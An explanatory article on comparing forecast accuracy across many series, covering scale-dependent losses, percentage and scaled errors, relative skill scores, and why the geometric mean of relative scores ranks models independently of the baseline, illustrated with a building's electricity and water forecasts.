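# Relative skill scores for comparing forecasts across many series

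## Why can average losses not be compared across series of different scales?

A relative skill score measures forecast accuracy by dividing a model's average loss, a number for how bad its forecasts were, by the average loss of a simple baseline forecast on the same data. A model with half the baseline's average loss has a relative score of 0.5, whatever the data measure. Forecasters use these scores to judge a model on many quantities at once, such as electricity prices and wind output, or the sales of thousands of products. An average of the losses themselves is simpler to compute but can depend on the units in which the data were recorded.

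### Losses and their units

A series is a sequence of values in time order, such as the monthly sales of one product. A forecaster who knows the values up to some date predicts those of the next few periods. The number of periods predicted is the horizon. A point forecast gives one number per period. A probabilistic forecast also expresses uncertainty, either as a full distribution or as a few quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should fall below nine times in ten. A loss compares a forecast with the outcome, and lower values are better.

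For a point forecast $f$ and an outcome $y$ the simplest loss is the absolute error, $|y-f|$. Its average over $n$ forecasts is the mean absolute error, or MAE:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-f_t|$$

Squared error, $(y-f)^2$, puts more weight on large misses. Its average is the mean squared error (MSE), and the square root of that average is the root mean squared error (RMSE). If a series is measured in kilowatt-hours, its MAE and RMSE are in kilowatt-hours and its MSE is in squared kilowatt-hours. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call such losses scale-dependent. They point out that an MAE of 10 is presumably good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1.

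The common losses for probabilistic forecasts carry units too. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, applies to a forecast $q$ of the $\tau$-quantile. It equals $\tau(y-q)$ when the outcome lies above $q$ and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ when it lies below. With $\tau=0.9$, an outcome 10 units above the forecast costs 9 and an outcome 10 units below costs 1. For a full distribution $F$, where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than $x$, a standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

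$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\right)^2dx$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. This difference has no units, but the integral is over the data's values, which are in kilowatt-hours, so the CRPS is also in kilowatt-hours.

Epidemiologists often collect prediction intervals instead of whole distributions. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the weighted interval score (WIS) for that purpose. Take an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$. Its interval score, $\text{IS}_\alpha$, is the width $u-l$ plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. An 80% interval from 90 to 110 with an outcome of 115 therefore costs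 20 + 10 × 5 = 70. With $K$ intervals and a median $m$,

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

This equals twice the average quantile loss across the median and all the interval ends. It approximates the CRPS when there are many evenly spaced intervals. Both scores reduce to the absolute error when the forecast is a single point.

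The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, is an exception. A change of units shifts it by the same constant for every model, so the differences between models stay the same. But computing it requires a full density, which a list of quantiles does not provide.

### One set of forecasts, two rankings

Suppose a building manager wants monthly forecasts of electricity use in kilowatt-hours (series A) and water use in cubic metres (series B). The manager compares two models, P and Q, with two simple baselines. The naive forecast repeats last month's value, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.

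| Forecast | MAE, series A (kWh) | MAE, series B (m³) | Plain average | Average with series A in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,000 | 10 | 505 | 5.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 500 | 20 | 260 | 10.25 |
| Model P | 400 | 8 | 204 | 4.2 |
| Model Q | 480 | 6 | 243 | 3.24 |

P has the lower plain average loss, 204 against 243 for Q. If the manager records electricity in megawatt-hours instead, Q has the lower average, 3.24 against 4.2, and the order of the two baselines also reverses, although no forecast has changed. P's loss is 80 kWh lower on series A and Q's is 2 m³ lower on series B, so P's advantage on A counts as 80 in kilowatt-hours but only 0.08 in megawatt-hours, while Q's advantage on B remains 2. If a new unit multiplies the numbers of series A by $c$, P has the lower average whenever $80c$ exceeds 2, that is, for any $c$ above 1/40. The effect is stronger under squared error,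 because multiplying the data by a thousand multiplies the loss by a million.

This problem affected the M-competition of 1982, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. The economist Arnold Zellner later declared a Bayesian method the winner because it had the lowest RMSE. The statistician Chris Chatfield then found that five series dominated the RMSE ranking and the other 996 had little influence on it, as Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also traces good MSE results in the competition to a small number of series, and attributes this to scale.

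Armstrong and Collopy also tested the reliability of such rankings by ranking between 11 and 13 methods separately on five subsamples of the M-competition series and checking whether the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation between subsamples was 0.20 with RMSE, 0.50 with mean percentage errors, and 0.53 with a geometric mean of errors relative to a naive forecast. They calculated that, for forecasts one year ahead, a study using RMSE would need 170 series to match one using those relative errors on 18 series. Scale probably explains only part of RMSE's poor result, since squaring magnifies any large error, including one on a small-scale series.

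*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on questions about future events. It reports the weighted interval score (WIS) in each question's own units and never averages the raw values across questions.

### Units and difficulty

Average losses may not be comparable even across series with the same units, because series also differ in how predictable they are. Armstrong and Collopy treat the scale of the data and the amount of change over the forecast horizon as separate problems. A product that sells about 1,000 units every month is easier to forecast than one whose sales swing between 200 and 1,800, though both series have the same unit and the same average.

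Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, isolate the effect of difficulty with two normally distributed outcomes that both have mean 0 but have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If two models are compared on average CRPS, the one with the better forecast for the more variable outcome will probably win, even if it is much worse on the other. When a forecast is off by a given small fraction of the standard deviation, the extra loss is proportional to the standard deviation under CRPS and MAE, and to its square under MSE, so the more variable outcome counts 10 times as much under CRPS and MAE and 100 times as much under MSE. For the same reason, the average CRPS in a test of spatial models depends mostly on locations far from any other measurement, and little on those with plenty of nearby data.

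An MAE alone does not separate the two causes. If the building uses 10,000 kWh and 1,000 m³ in an average month, the naive forecast misses by 10% of the usual level for electricity and by 1% for water. Percentages remove the units, but series A still has ten times the weight of series B because it is harder to predict. Epidemiologists study such differences for their own sake. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* examines whether some pathogens and seasons are intrinsically harder to forecast than others.

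Rankings should not depend on the units of the series, because units are arbitrary. Some series are also harder to forecast than others, and whether the hard ones should count for more depends on the purpose of the comparison. The three main ways to keep units and difficulty from dominating the comparison are to divide the errors by the actual values, by the past variation of the series, or by a baseline's loss on the same cases.

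### Dividing by the actual values

The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, divides each error by the outcome:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-f_t|}{|y_t|}$$

Percentage error is easy to explain to a manager, but it fails on many real series. It becomes very large when an outcome is close to zero and is undefined when the outcome is exactly zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows this with the monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation and the sales of a lubricant in large containers, both of which include exact zeros. Percentage error also makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. The same temperature forecast has different percentage errors in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the comparison still depends on the units.

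MAPE also favours low forecasts. For a quantity that cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, repeat an example in which outcomes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50. The natural forecast is 30, but 22 achieves a better MAPE. According to *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is the median of the distribution obtained by dividing the probability density at each value $y$ by $y$. This median never exceeds the ordinary one, and in the example it is √(10 × 50), or about 22.4. A forecast of 22 has an expected percentage error of about 38%, against 44% for a forecast of 30, even though its expected absolute error is larger, 11.6 against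 10. Squaring the percentage errors lowers the best forecast further, to about 20.1 by the formula in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009).

This tilt matters in practice. Davydenko and Fildes studied 412 products of a European maker of household and personal care goods, whose staff often adjusted the statistical forecasts by hand. Where staff had adjusted upwards, the MAPE rose from 39% to 62%. But when Davydenko and Fildes divided the adjusted forecasts' MAE by the statistical forecasts' MAE for each product and averaged the ratios, they found an improvement of 4%. Much of the rise in MAPE came from months of low demand, when a moderate error is a very large percentage of demand.

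Variants of the MAPE fix one fault but tend to introduce another. The symmetric MAPE divides the error by the average of outcome and forecast. For an outcome of 100, a forecast of 90 gives an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 110 gives 9.5%, so the bias is now towards high forecasts. Dividing a series' total error by the total of its actual values avoids problems with single outcomes near zero, but Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this total represents the scale of a series poorly when it has a strong trend.

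### Dividing by past variation

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to avoid infinite and undefined values. It divides the errors by the average error that the naive forecast made on the past data of the same series. If the past data run from period 1 to period $T$, and the $n$ forecasts come after them,

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+n}|y_t-f_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

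The denominator of the MASE is the average size of the change from one period to the next. It can be computed for series with zeros or negative values, and it is zero only if the series never changed. A MASE of 2 means that the errors were on average twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step-ahead errors on past data. Because a volatile series has a large denominator, the MASE adjusts for difficulty as well as for units.

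The adjustment assumes that the past is a fair guide to the test period. Suppose electricity use had changed by only 500 kWh a month in the past, and then became so erratic that the naive forecast missed by 1,000 kWh, as in the table. Model P, with its MAE of 400, gets a MASE of 0.8, which looks like a small gain, even though its error was 60% lower than the naive forecast's in the same months. Hewamalage and colleagues add that forecasts for a year ahead can have a MASE far above 1 merely because the denominator comes from the easier task of forecasting one step ahead. Using the same horizon in the denominator solves this but makes the measure less simple. Davydenko and Fildes observe that the denominator can also be small by chance on short series, and a few such series then distort the average.

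### Dividing by a baseline's loss on the same cases

The remaining option is to divide the model's loss by the loss of a baseline that forecasts the same periods. With the naive forecast as baseline, model P has relative scores of 0.4 on series A and 0.8 on series B, and model Q has 0.48 and 0.6. Switching to megawatt-hours doesn't change these scores, since 0.4/1 equals 400/1,000. Erratic test months affect the baseline's loss as well as the model's. A skill score is 1 minus the relative score, so higher is better.

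*EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) uses this method for that reason. It scores daily forecasts for six European power market zones, with prices in euros per megawatt-hour and wind, solar and total load in megawatts. For each series, it divides the sum of a model's absolute errors by the sum of the absolute errors, on the same days, of a forecast that repeats the value from one week earlier. Summing before dividing matters because a ratio calculated for each forecast separately would be infinite whenever the baseline was exactly right. Hyndman and Koehler found that this happens often with naive forecasts, because real series often repeat a value. The division does not completely remove differences in difficulty between series. The weekly baseline is weak for wind and solar, so Genov and colleagues expect ratios well below 1 there and do not treat the baseline as a measure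 of how hard a series is to forecast.

### When a plain total is right

Sometimes the large series should dominate. Suppose every missed kilowatt-hour costs the building's owner 0.25 euros and every missed cubic metre of water costs 4 euros. Model P's errors then cost 100 + 32 = 132 euros a month and model Q's cost 120 + 24 = 144, so P is the better choice. The prices determine how much an error in one series counts relative to an error in the other, which in the plain average depended on an arbitrary choice of units. Converting both costs into dollars changes the totals but not the ranking, because it multiplies them by the same factor.

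In such a case, a relative score would discard information that the owner needs. Armstrong and Collopy make this objection to relative errors in general. Cutting an error from 40 to 20 earns the same credit as cutting it from 10 to 5, although the first reduction is four times as large. They consider relative errors typically inappropriate for managerial decisions.

In Bolin and Wallin's example of forecasting disease cases by county, removing the effect of scale would make each person in a small county count for more than each person in a large one. Bracher and colleagues have defended scores that grow with case numbers because they emphasize the situations that matter most for public health. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* objects that such scores give little weight to predicting an upswing while numbers are still low. It recommends transforming forecasts and outcomes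 before scoring them, for instance by taking logarithms, which turns differences into ratios. Both positions are reasonable because forecasts have different uses. Planning hospital beds in a large state requires absolute numbers, while early warning requires something closer to growth rates. For electricity, Genov and colleagues give every series equal weight and accept that their ranking measures performance across forecasting problems, not where most energy is at stake.

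## What does dividing by a baseline's loss achieve?

Dividing by a baseline's loss removes the units of the data if the loss meets a few conditions. The result still depends on which loss the forecaster chose and on how predictable the series is.

### Definitions

Let $L(f,y)$ be the loss of a forecast $f$ when the outcome is $y$. Suppose that a model and a baseline forecast the same $n$ cases, and that their forecasts for case $t$ are $f_t$ and $b_t$. The relative score $r$ and the skill score $s$ are

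$$r=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}L(f_t,y_t)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}L(b_t,y_t)},\qquad s=1-r$$

Both are estimates from a limited number of cases. The quantities behind them use expected losses, which are averages over everything that could have happened:

$$R=\frac{E[L(f,Y)]}{E[L(b,Y)]},\qquad S=1-R$$

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) define skill this way in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*. They call $R$ the relative accuracy and regard the choice between $R$ and $S$ as a matter of taste, since each follows from the other. As the number of cases grows, $r$ approaches $R$ if the average losses approach their expected values.

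In the building manager's example, with the naive forecast as baseline, the scores are:

| Forecast | Relative score, series A | Skill score, series A | Relative score, series B | Skill score, series B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Model P | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model Q | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Skill scores have an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit. The seasonal naive forecast has half the loss of the naive forecast on series A, for a skill score of 0.5, and twice the loss on series B, for a skill score of −1.

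Within one series, the division never changes the order of the models, because every model's loss is divided by the same number. On series A, P beats Q with a loss of 400 kilowatt-hours to 480, and with a relative score of 0.4 to 0.48. The division lets readers compare results between series and judge the size of an improvement. It can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

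### Why the units cancel

Suppose the manager multiplies every outcome and every forecast in a series by a positive number $c$. With $c=1/1000$, kilowatt-hours become megawatt-hours. Each absolute error becomes $|cy-cf|=c|y-f|$, and each squared error becomes $c^2(y-f)^2$. Mathematicians call a loss homogeneous of degree $k$ if

$$L(cf,cy)=c^kL(f,y)\quad\text{for every } c>0$$

The absolute error, the quantile loss, the CRPS and the WIS have degree 1. Squared error has degree 2, and the absolute percentage error has degree 0. For any such loss, the relative score after the change of units is

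$$\frac{\sum_t L(cf_t,cy_t)}{\sum_t L(cb_t,cy_t)}=\frac{c^k\sum_t L(f_t,y_t)}{c^k\sum_t L(b_t,y_t)}=r$$

If a model's MSE is 250,000 squared kilowatt-hours and the baseline's is 1,250,000, converting to squared megawatt-hours changes the values to 0.25 and 1.25, but their ratio is still 0.2.

Fissler and Pesenti (2022), in *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions*, prove a version of this result for a skill score that measures the value of information. The score compares the best forecast with a piece of information to a baseline, the best forecast without it. The proof also requires the best forecast to scale by the factor $c$ when the data do. Means, quantiles and naive forecasts scale this way, but a fitted model may not. If its settings suit data in the thousands, refitting it in megawatt-hours could produce forecasts that differ by more than the unit conversion, which could change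 the relative score.

Adding a constant to the data doesn't change the ratio either, provided the loss depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* also covers this case. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, turns average errors of 2 and 4 degrees into 3.6 and 7.2 degrees, and their ratio stays at 0.5. Relative MAE therefore avoids the problem that percentage errors have with temperatures.

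Nonlinear transformations of the outcome can change the skill score. Fissler and Pesenti consider an outcome that equals the exponential of the sum of two independent standard normal variables. One forecaster knows the first variable, the baseline forecaster knows neither, and both forecast the mean as well as their information allows. Under squared error, the better-informed forecaster has a skill score of 0.5 for the logarithm of the outcome but only about 0.27 for the outcome itself.

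Transforming the forecast variable can even change which of two forecasts scores better. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) constructs two probabilistic forecasts of wind speed whose order under the CRPS switches when the observed speed passes 11.5. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, and after cubing, the switch occurs at a speed of about 11.9. If the observed speed falls between these values, the forecast that scores better for speed scores worse for power. Dividing by a baseline's loss cannot change either order, because it divides both forecasts' losses by the same number.

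### Three conditions

Both losses must be calculated on the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery point out that if the cases differ, the comparison mixes forecasting ability with the difficulty of the cases. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, also compares the two forecasts on the same data. Suppose the naive forecast's MAE of 1,000 kWh comes from six calm months with an average error of 400 and six erratic months with an average error of 1,600. A model that forecasts only the calm months, and is as accurate in them as the naive forecast, has an MAE of 400. Dividing by 1,000 gives it a relative score of 0.4, the same as model P. Dividing by the naive forecast's MAE for those months, also 400, gives the correct value, 1.

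The baseline's average loss must also be above zero. If a spare part sells nothing for a year, a naive forecast of zero is right every month, and the ratio has no finite value. Pohle and colleagues consider this a mild condition for expected losses, because with the usual loss functions only a forecaster with perfect foresight has an expected loss of zero. But in a short test period, a simple baseline can be exactly right by luck.

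Finally, a loss of zero must mean a perfect forecast. Adding 500 kWh to every loss would leave the order of the models unchanged, but P's relative score would become 900/1,500 = 0.6 instead of 0.4. A percentage of a loss with an arbitrary zero has no more meaning than the statement that 20°C is twice as warm as 10°C. If the loss of a perfect forecast is known, the general skill formula that Gneiting and Raftery give can correct for it:

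$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{model}}-\bar L_{\text{baseline}}}{\bar L_{\text{perfect}}-\bar L_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here each $\bar L$ is an average loss. With the extra 500 kWh, P's skill score is (900 − 1,500)/(500 − 1,500) = 0.6, the same as before. When a perfect forecast has zero loss, the formula reduces to $1-r$.

### Why the logarithmic score needs differences

The logarithmic score fails these conditions when the forecast is a probability density. A density is a probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit and can exceed 1. Suppose that a model's density at one month's electricity use is 0.002 per kWh and the baseline's is 0.0005 per kWh. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

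| Unit | Model's density | Baseline's density | Model's log score | Baseline's log score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kWh | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 8.97 | 10.97 | 0.82 | −2 |
| MWh | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| GWh | 2,000 | 500 | −10.97 | −8.97 | 1.22 | −2 |

Taken as relative scores, these ratios would make the same forecast 18% better than the baseline, better than perfect, or 22% worse than the baseline. Multiplying the data by $c$ divides every density $p$ by $c$, and

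$$-\log_2\frac{p}{c}=-\log_2 p+\log_2 c$$

The constant drops out of the difference between the two scores but not out of their ratio.

The general skill formula does not help with the log score of a density, because a perfect forecast would put all its probability on a single point, where the density is infinite and the log score is minus infinity. Pohle and colleagues therefore rule out skill scores based on this score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) also finds the skill form uninformative here. For discrete events, such as rain or no rain, a forecast that gave probability 1 to what happened has a log score of 0, so a skill score is at least defined.

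Researchers therefore compare average log scores by subtraction. Du explains that with base-2 logarithms, a difference of 1 bit means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did, on average. The difference of 2 bits in the table corresponds to four times the probability. Because these differences don't carry the units of the data, an analyst can average them over electricity and water without dividing first.

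According to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017), changing the unit by a factor of $c$ preserves the ranking of forecasts exactly when it multiplies differences in loss by a power of $c$. Bolin and Wallin call this property difference homogeneity. It is weaker than homogeneity of the loss itself, and the log score has it with a power of zero. Du proves the stronger result that differences in log score stay the same under any smooth one-to-one transformation, so comparing forecasts of wind speed gives the same answer as comparing the equivalent forecasts of wind power. However, the log score gives an infinite loss to a forecast that assigned the outcome zero density, and one such case makes the average infinite.

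### The percentage depends on the loss

Suppose a model's RMSE is 0.9 times the baseline's, a skill score of 10%. Its MSE is 0.9² = 0.81 times the baseline's, which gives the same forecasts a skill score of 19%. In general, an RMSE ratio of $r$ corresponds to an MSE skill score of

$$1-r^2=(1-r)(1+r)$$

For small improvements, the MSE skill score is almost twice the RMSE skill score. A report of "20% better" therefore means little unless the reader knows which loss was used.

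MAE and RMSE have no fixed conversion, and they can disagree about which forecast is better. Suppose a model misses by 3 units in each of four months, while the baseline is exactly right in three months and misses by 8 units in the other. The model's relative MAE is 3/2 = 1.5, and its relative RMSE is 3/4 = 0.75. The model is therefore 50% worse than the baseline on MAE but 25% better on RMSE, and the choice between the two measures depends on how much a single large miss matters.

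Fissler and Pesenti show that such reversals can occur even among losses whose units cancel and whose best forecast is the same. They simulate an insurance portfolio in which 80% of claims are small and the rest are large, and forecast the 0.9 quantile of the claim. Under a loss of degree 0, knowing whether the claim is small or large gives a skill score of 0.45, and knowing how big a large claim would be gives 0.19. Under a loss of degree 4, which puts far more weight on large values, the ranking reverses and the two scores are 0.32 and 0.50.

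### Does the percentage have a useful meaning?

Wheatcroft argues that skill scores often mislead, partly because a perfect score is usually unattainable. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time. Even a model with exactly the right physics could at best produce a probability distribution for next week's temperature. A forecaster with a skill score of 0.6 has therefore achieved more than 60% of the possible improvement, since some of the remaining 40% is unattainable. Wheatcroft would prefer to measure the improvement against the best possible probabilistic forecast, but nobody knows what loss that forecast would have.

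The distortion can be large. Suppose no forecaster could get the MAE below 350 kWh for electricity or 5 m³ for water. Model Q has then achieved 80% of the possible improvement in both cases (520 of 650 kWh and 4 of 5 m³), but its skill scores are 0.52 for electricity and 0.4 for water.

Pohle and colleagues accept that even the best possible forecast has a skill score below 1, and that this maximum is usually unknown. The score therefore can't be read as a share of the possible gain, but it can still be read as a percentage reduction in the baseline's loss, which requires no assumption about what is possible. For example, P's average error on electricity is 60% smaller than the naive forecast's, whatever the maximum score is.

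Wheatcroft also objects that the skill form discards the meaning of a difference in scores. A 25% reduction in MAE is easy to understand, because it is a reduction in the average distance between forecast and outcome. A 25% reduction in MSE is harder to interpret, and the loss of meaning is worst with the log score. For a discrete event, lowering the average log score from 2 bits to 1 gives a skill score of 0.5, and so does lowering it from 10 bits to 5. The first change doubles the typical probability on the outcome, from 1/4 to 1/2, while the second raises it 32-fold, from 1/1,024 to 1/32. Wheatcroft also finds that skill scores are biased in small samples.

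Wheatcroft concludes that raw scores in meaningful units are often more informative. Pohle and colleagues instead assume that the size of an average score usually can't be interpreted. Few readers know whether an average CRPS of 0.8 is good, or whether lowering it by 0.05 is worth the effort. They can more easily judge a percentage. A new method might be worth adopting if it has 10% skill over a simple benchmark, but not if it has 1%.

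Percentages are appealing but need care, as one of their own applications shows. They compare two versions of a model of US growth, inflation and interest rates, one with parameters that change over time and one with fixed parameters. The changing parameters improve forecasts of the mean by about 1.8% and probabilistic forecasts by about 6.2%. The first figure is based on squared error and the second on a loss of the CRPS type, which has degree 1. Measured by RMSE, the first improvement is only about 0.9%, so the gap between the two is wider than it appears from the published percentages.

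Wheatcroft's case is strongest for comparing two forecasts of one quantity, where the units are familiar or the log score is available. It is weaker for many series. P's advantage over the naive forecast is 600 kWh on one series and 2 m³ on the other, and we can't compare these differences directly because they are in different units, which is the problem the ratio solved.

### Differences in predictability remain

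Dividing by the baseline's loss removes any factor that multiplies the forecast's loss and the baseline's loss equally. If all the movements in a series and the forecasts of them double in size, the relative score stays the same. But series also differ in how far the best possible forecast can improve on the baseline, and the division does not remove that difference. The lowest relative score anyone could expect on a given series is the expected loss of the best possible forecast divided by that of the baseline.

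The best achievable relative score depends on the series. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable change with an average of zero. The naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is then the best possible, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain. Any apparent improvement on it is luck, so the best expected relative score is 1. If monthly sales instead vary independently around a fixed average with variance $v$, the best forecast is that average, and its expected squared error is $v$. The naive forecast's error is the difference between two independent values, which has an expected square of $2v$, so the best relative MSE is 0.5.

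The best possible forecaster therefore scores zero skill on the first series and 50% on the second, even though the second has no pattern from month to month. On the sales series, a relative MSE of 0.7 would be a poor result. On many real series that are close to random walks, such as stock prices and wind power, Hewamalage and colleagues expect improvements of only a few percent over the naive forecast.

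Gneiting and Raftery report that meteorologists introduced skill scores partly to separate a forecaster's ability from the predictability of the weather. Bolin and Wallin observe that this could work if the baseline reflects the differences in predictability. The baseline's loss would have to be proportional to the loss of the best possible forecast, so that the lowest achievable ratio was the same for every series. The naive forecast does not meet this requirement for the random walk and the sales series.

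Differences in difficulty also remain within a series, because the forecaster averages the losses before dividing. In the electricity series with its calm and erratic months, a model might have an average error of 200 kWh in the calm months and 1,440 kWh in the erratic ones, giving relative scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Over the whole year its relative score is 820/1,000 = 0.82, much closer to the score for the erratic months, because they account for 80% of the baseline's loss.

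## How should relative scores be averaged over many series?

Comparing models over hundreds of series requires combining each model's relative scores into one number, and the type of average can determine which model ranks first. Many forecasting benchmarks use the geometric mean because it ranks the models in the same order whatever the baseline. However, it can give the wrong order when the losses add up to a financial cost.

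### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose there are $m$ series. On series $i$ the model's average loss is $L_i$, the baseline's is $B_i$, and the relative score is $r_i=L_i/B_i$. The arithmetic mean $A$, the geometric mean $G$ and the ratio of totals $T$ are

$$A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i,\qquad G=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}r_i\right)^{1/m}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln r_i\right),\qquad T=\frac{\sum_i L_i}{\sum_i B_i}$$

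In the building manager's example, the relative scores against the naive forecast are 0.4 and 0.8 for model P and 0.48 and 0.6 for model Q. Against the seasonal naive forecast they are 0.8 and 0.4 for P and 0.96 and 0.3 for Q. The three procedures give these results:

| Procedure | Baseline | Model P | Model Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Naive | 0.60 | 0.54 | Q |
| Arithmetic mean | Seasonal naive | 0.60 | 0.63 | P |
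| Geometric mean | Naive | 0.566 | 0.537 | Q |
| Geometric mean | Seasonal naive | 0.566 | 0.537 | Q |
| Ratio of totals | Naive | 0.404 | 0.481 | P |
| Ratio of totals | Seasonal naive | 0.785 | 0.935 | P |

The better model depends on the baseline under the arithmetic mean, whereas under the ratio of totals P is better against both baselines, but only because the manager records electricity in kilowatt-hours. In megawatt-hours, Q is better against the naive forecast, with a ratio of 6.48/11 = 0.59 compared with 8.4/11 = 0.76 for P. The ranking by ratio of totals depends on the units just as the ranking by plain average loss does, because the ratio divides every model's total by the same number.

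### Why the arithmetic mean depends on the baseline

An arithmetic mean of relative scores is a weighted sum of losses in which series $i$ has weight $1/B_i$. With the naive baseline, the weights are 1/1,000 for electricity and 1/10 for water, so an error of 1 m³ counts as much as an error of 100 kWh. With the seasonal naive baseline, the weights are 1/500 and 1/20, so 1 m³ counts as much as 25 kWh. P leads by 80 kWh on electricity and Q leads by 2 m³ on water, so they tie when 1 m³ counts as much as 40 kWh. Q therefore wins with the naive baseline, and P wins with the seasonal naive baseline. By choosing a baseline, the manager also chooses how much errors in each series count, probably without meaning to.

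When the two baselines are compared with each other, the seasonal naive forecast has relative scores of 0.5 and 2 against the naive forecast, and the naive forecast has relative scores of 2 and 0.5 against the seasonal naive forecast. Both pairs average 1.25, so each baseline appears to be 25% worse than the other. *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a textbook on computer architecture, describes the same contradiction for two computers, where whichever computer is used as the reference appears to be 5.05 times as fast as the other.

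This happens because the arithmetic mean of the ratios $r_i$, multiplied by the arithmetic mean of their inverses $1/r_i$, is at least 1. The arithmetic mean therefore favors the forecast in the denominator, so two forecasts can each look worse than the other but can't each look better.

Davydenko and Fildes call this a bias towards overrating the benchmark, and they find it in the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Averaged over many series, the MASE is

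$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for series $i$, and $r_i$ is the model's MAE divided by the naive forecast's average error on the past data of that series. If a model halves the naive error on one series, its term falls by 0.5, but if it doubles the error on another, that term rises by 1. For two series of equal length the MASE is then 1.25, which suggests that the naive forecast is better.

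Whether this is a bias depends on the purpose of the average. If the baseline's errors cost the same amount on both series, the model saves half that amount on one and adds the full amount on the other. It therefore costs its user 25% more in total, as the arithmetic mean indicates. But 1.25 is misleading as a description of how the model usually compares with the baseline, because the model halved the error as often as it doubled it.

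### The geometric mean

The geometric mean of 1/2 and 2 is 1, so a halving and a doubling cancel. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended it for computer benchmarks, where analysts often divide each program's running time by the time on a reference machine. They proved that it is the only average $M$ of positive numbers with three properties:

1. If all the numbers are equal, the average is that number: $M(x,\dots,x)=x$.
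2. The order of the numbers does not matter.
3. The average of products is the product of the averages: $M(x_1y_1,\dots,x_my_m)=M(x_1,\dots,x_m)\,M(y_1,\dots,y_m)$.

For two numbers the proof takes one line:

$$M(a,b)^2=M(a,b)\,M(b,a)=M(ab,ba)=ab$$

The steps use the second, third and first properties in turn and give $M(a,b)=\sqrt{ab}$. The same argument extends to $m$ numbers, using the list $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and its other $m-1$ rotations, such as $x_2,\dots,x_m,x_1$. All $m$ lists have the same average because order does not matter. Multiplying them position by position gives $p=x_1x_2\cdots x_m$ in every position, so $M(x_1,\dots,x_m)^m=M(p,\dots,p)=p$, and $M$ is the $m$-th root of $p$.

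The third property makes the ranking independent of the baseline. On every series the model's loss equals its relative score times the baseline's loss, $L_i=r_iB_i$. It follows that

$$G(r_1,\dots,r_m)=\frac{G(L_1,\dots,L_m)}{G(B_1,\dots,B_m)}$$

A new baseline changes only the denominator, which is the same for all models, so the order of the models and the ratio between any two of their scores stay the same. P's geometric mean is 5.4% higher than Q's against every baseline. In the table, the scores are also the same for both baselines, but only because the two baselines happen to have the same geometric mean loss (1,000 × 10 = 500 × 20).

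The manager could rank the models without a baseline by comparing √(400 × 8) = 56.6 for P with √(480 × 6) = 53.7 for Q. But the unit of these numbers is the square root of a kilowatt-hour times a cubic metre, which readers can't interpret. Dividing the numbers by the baseline's geometric mean turns them into percentages.

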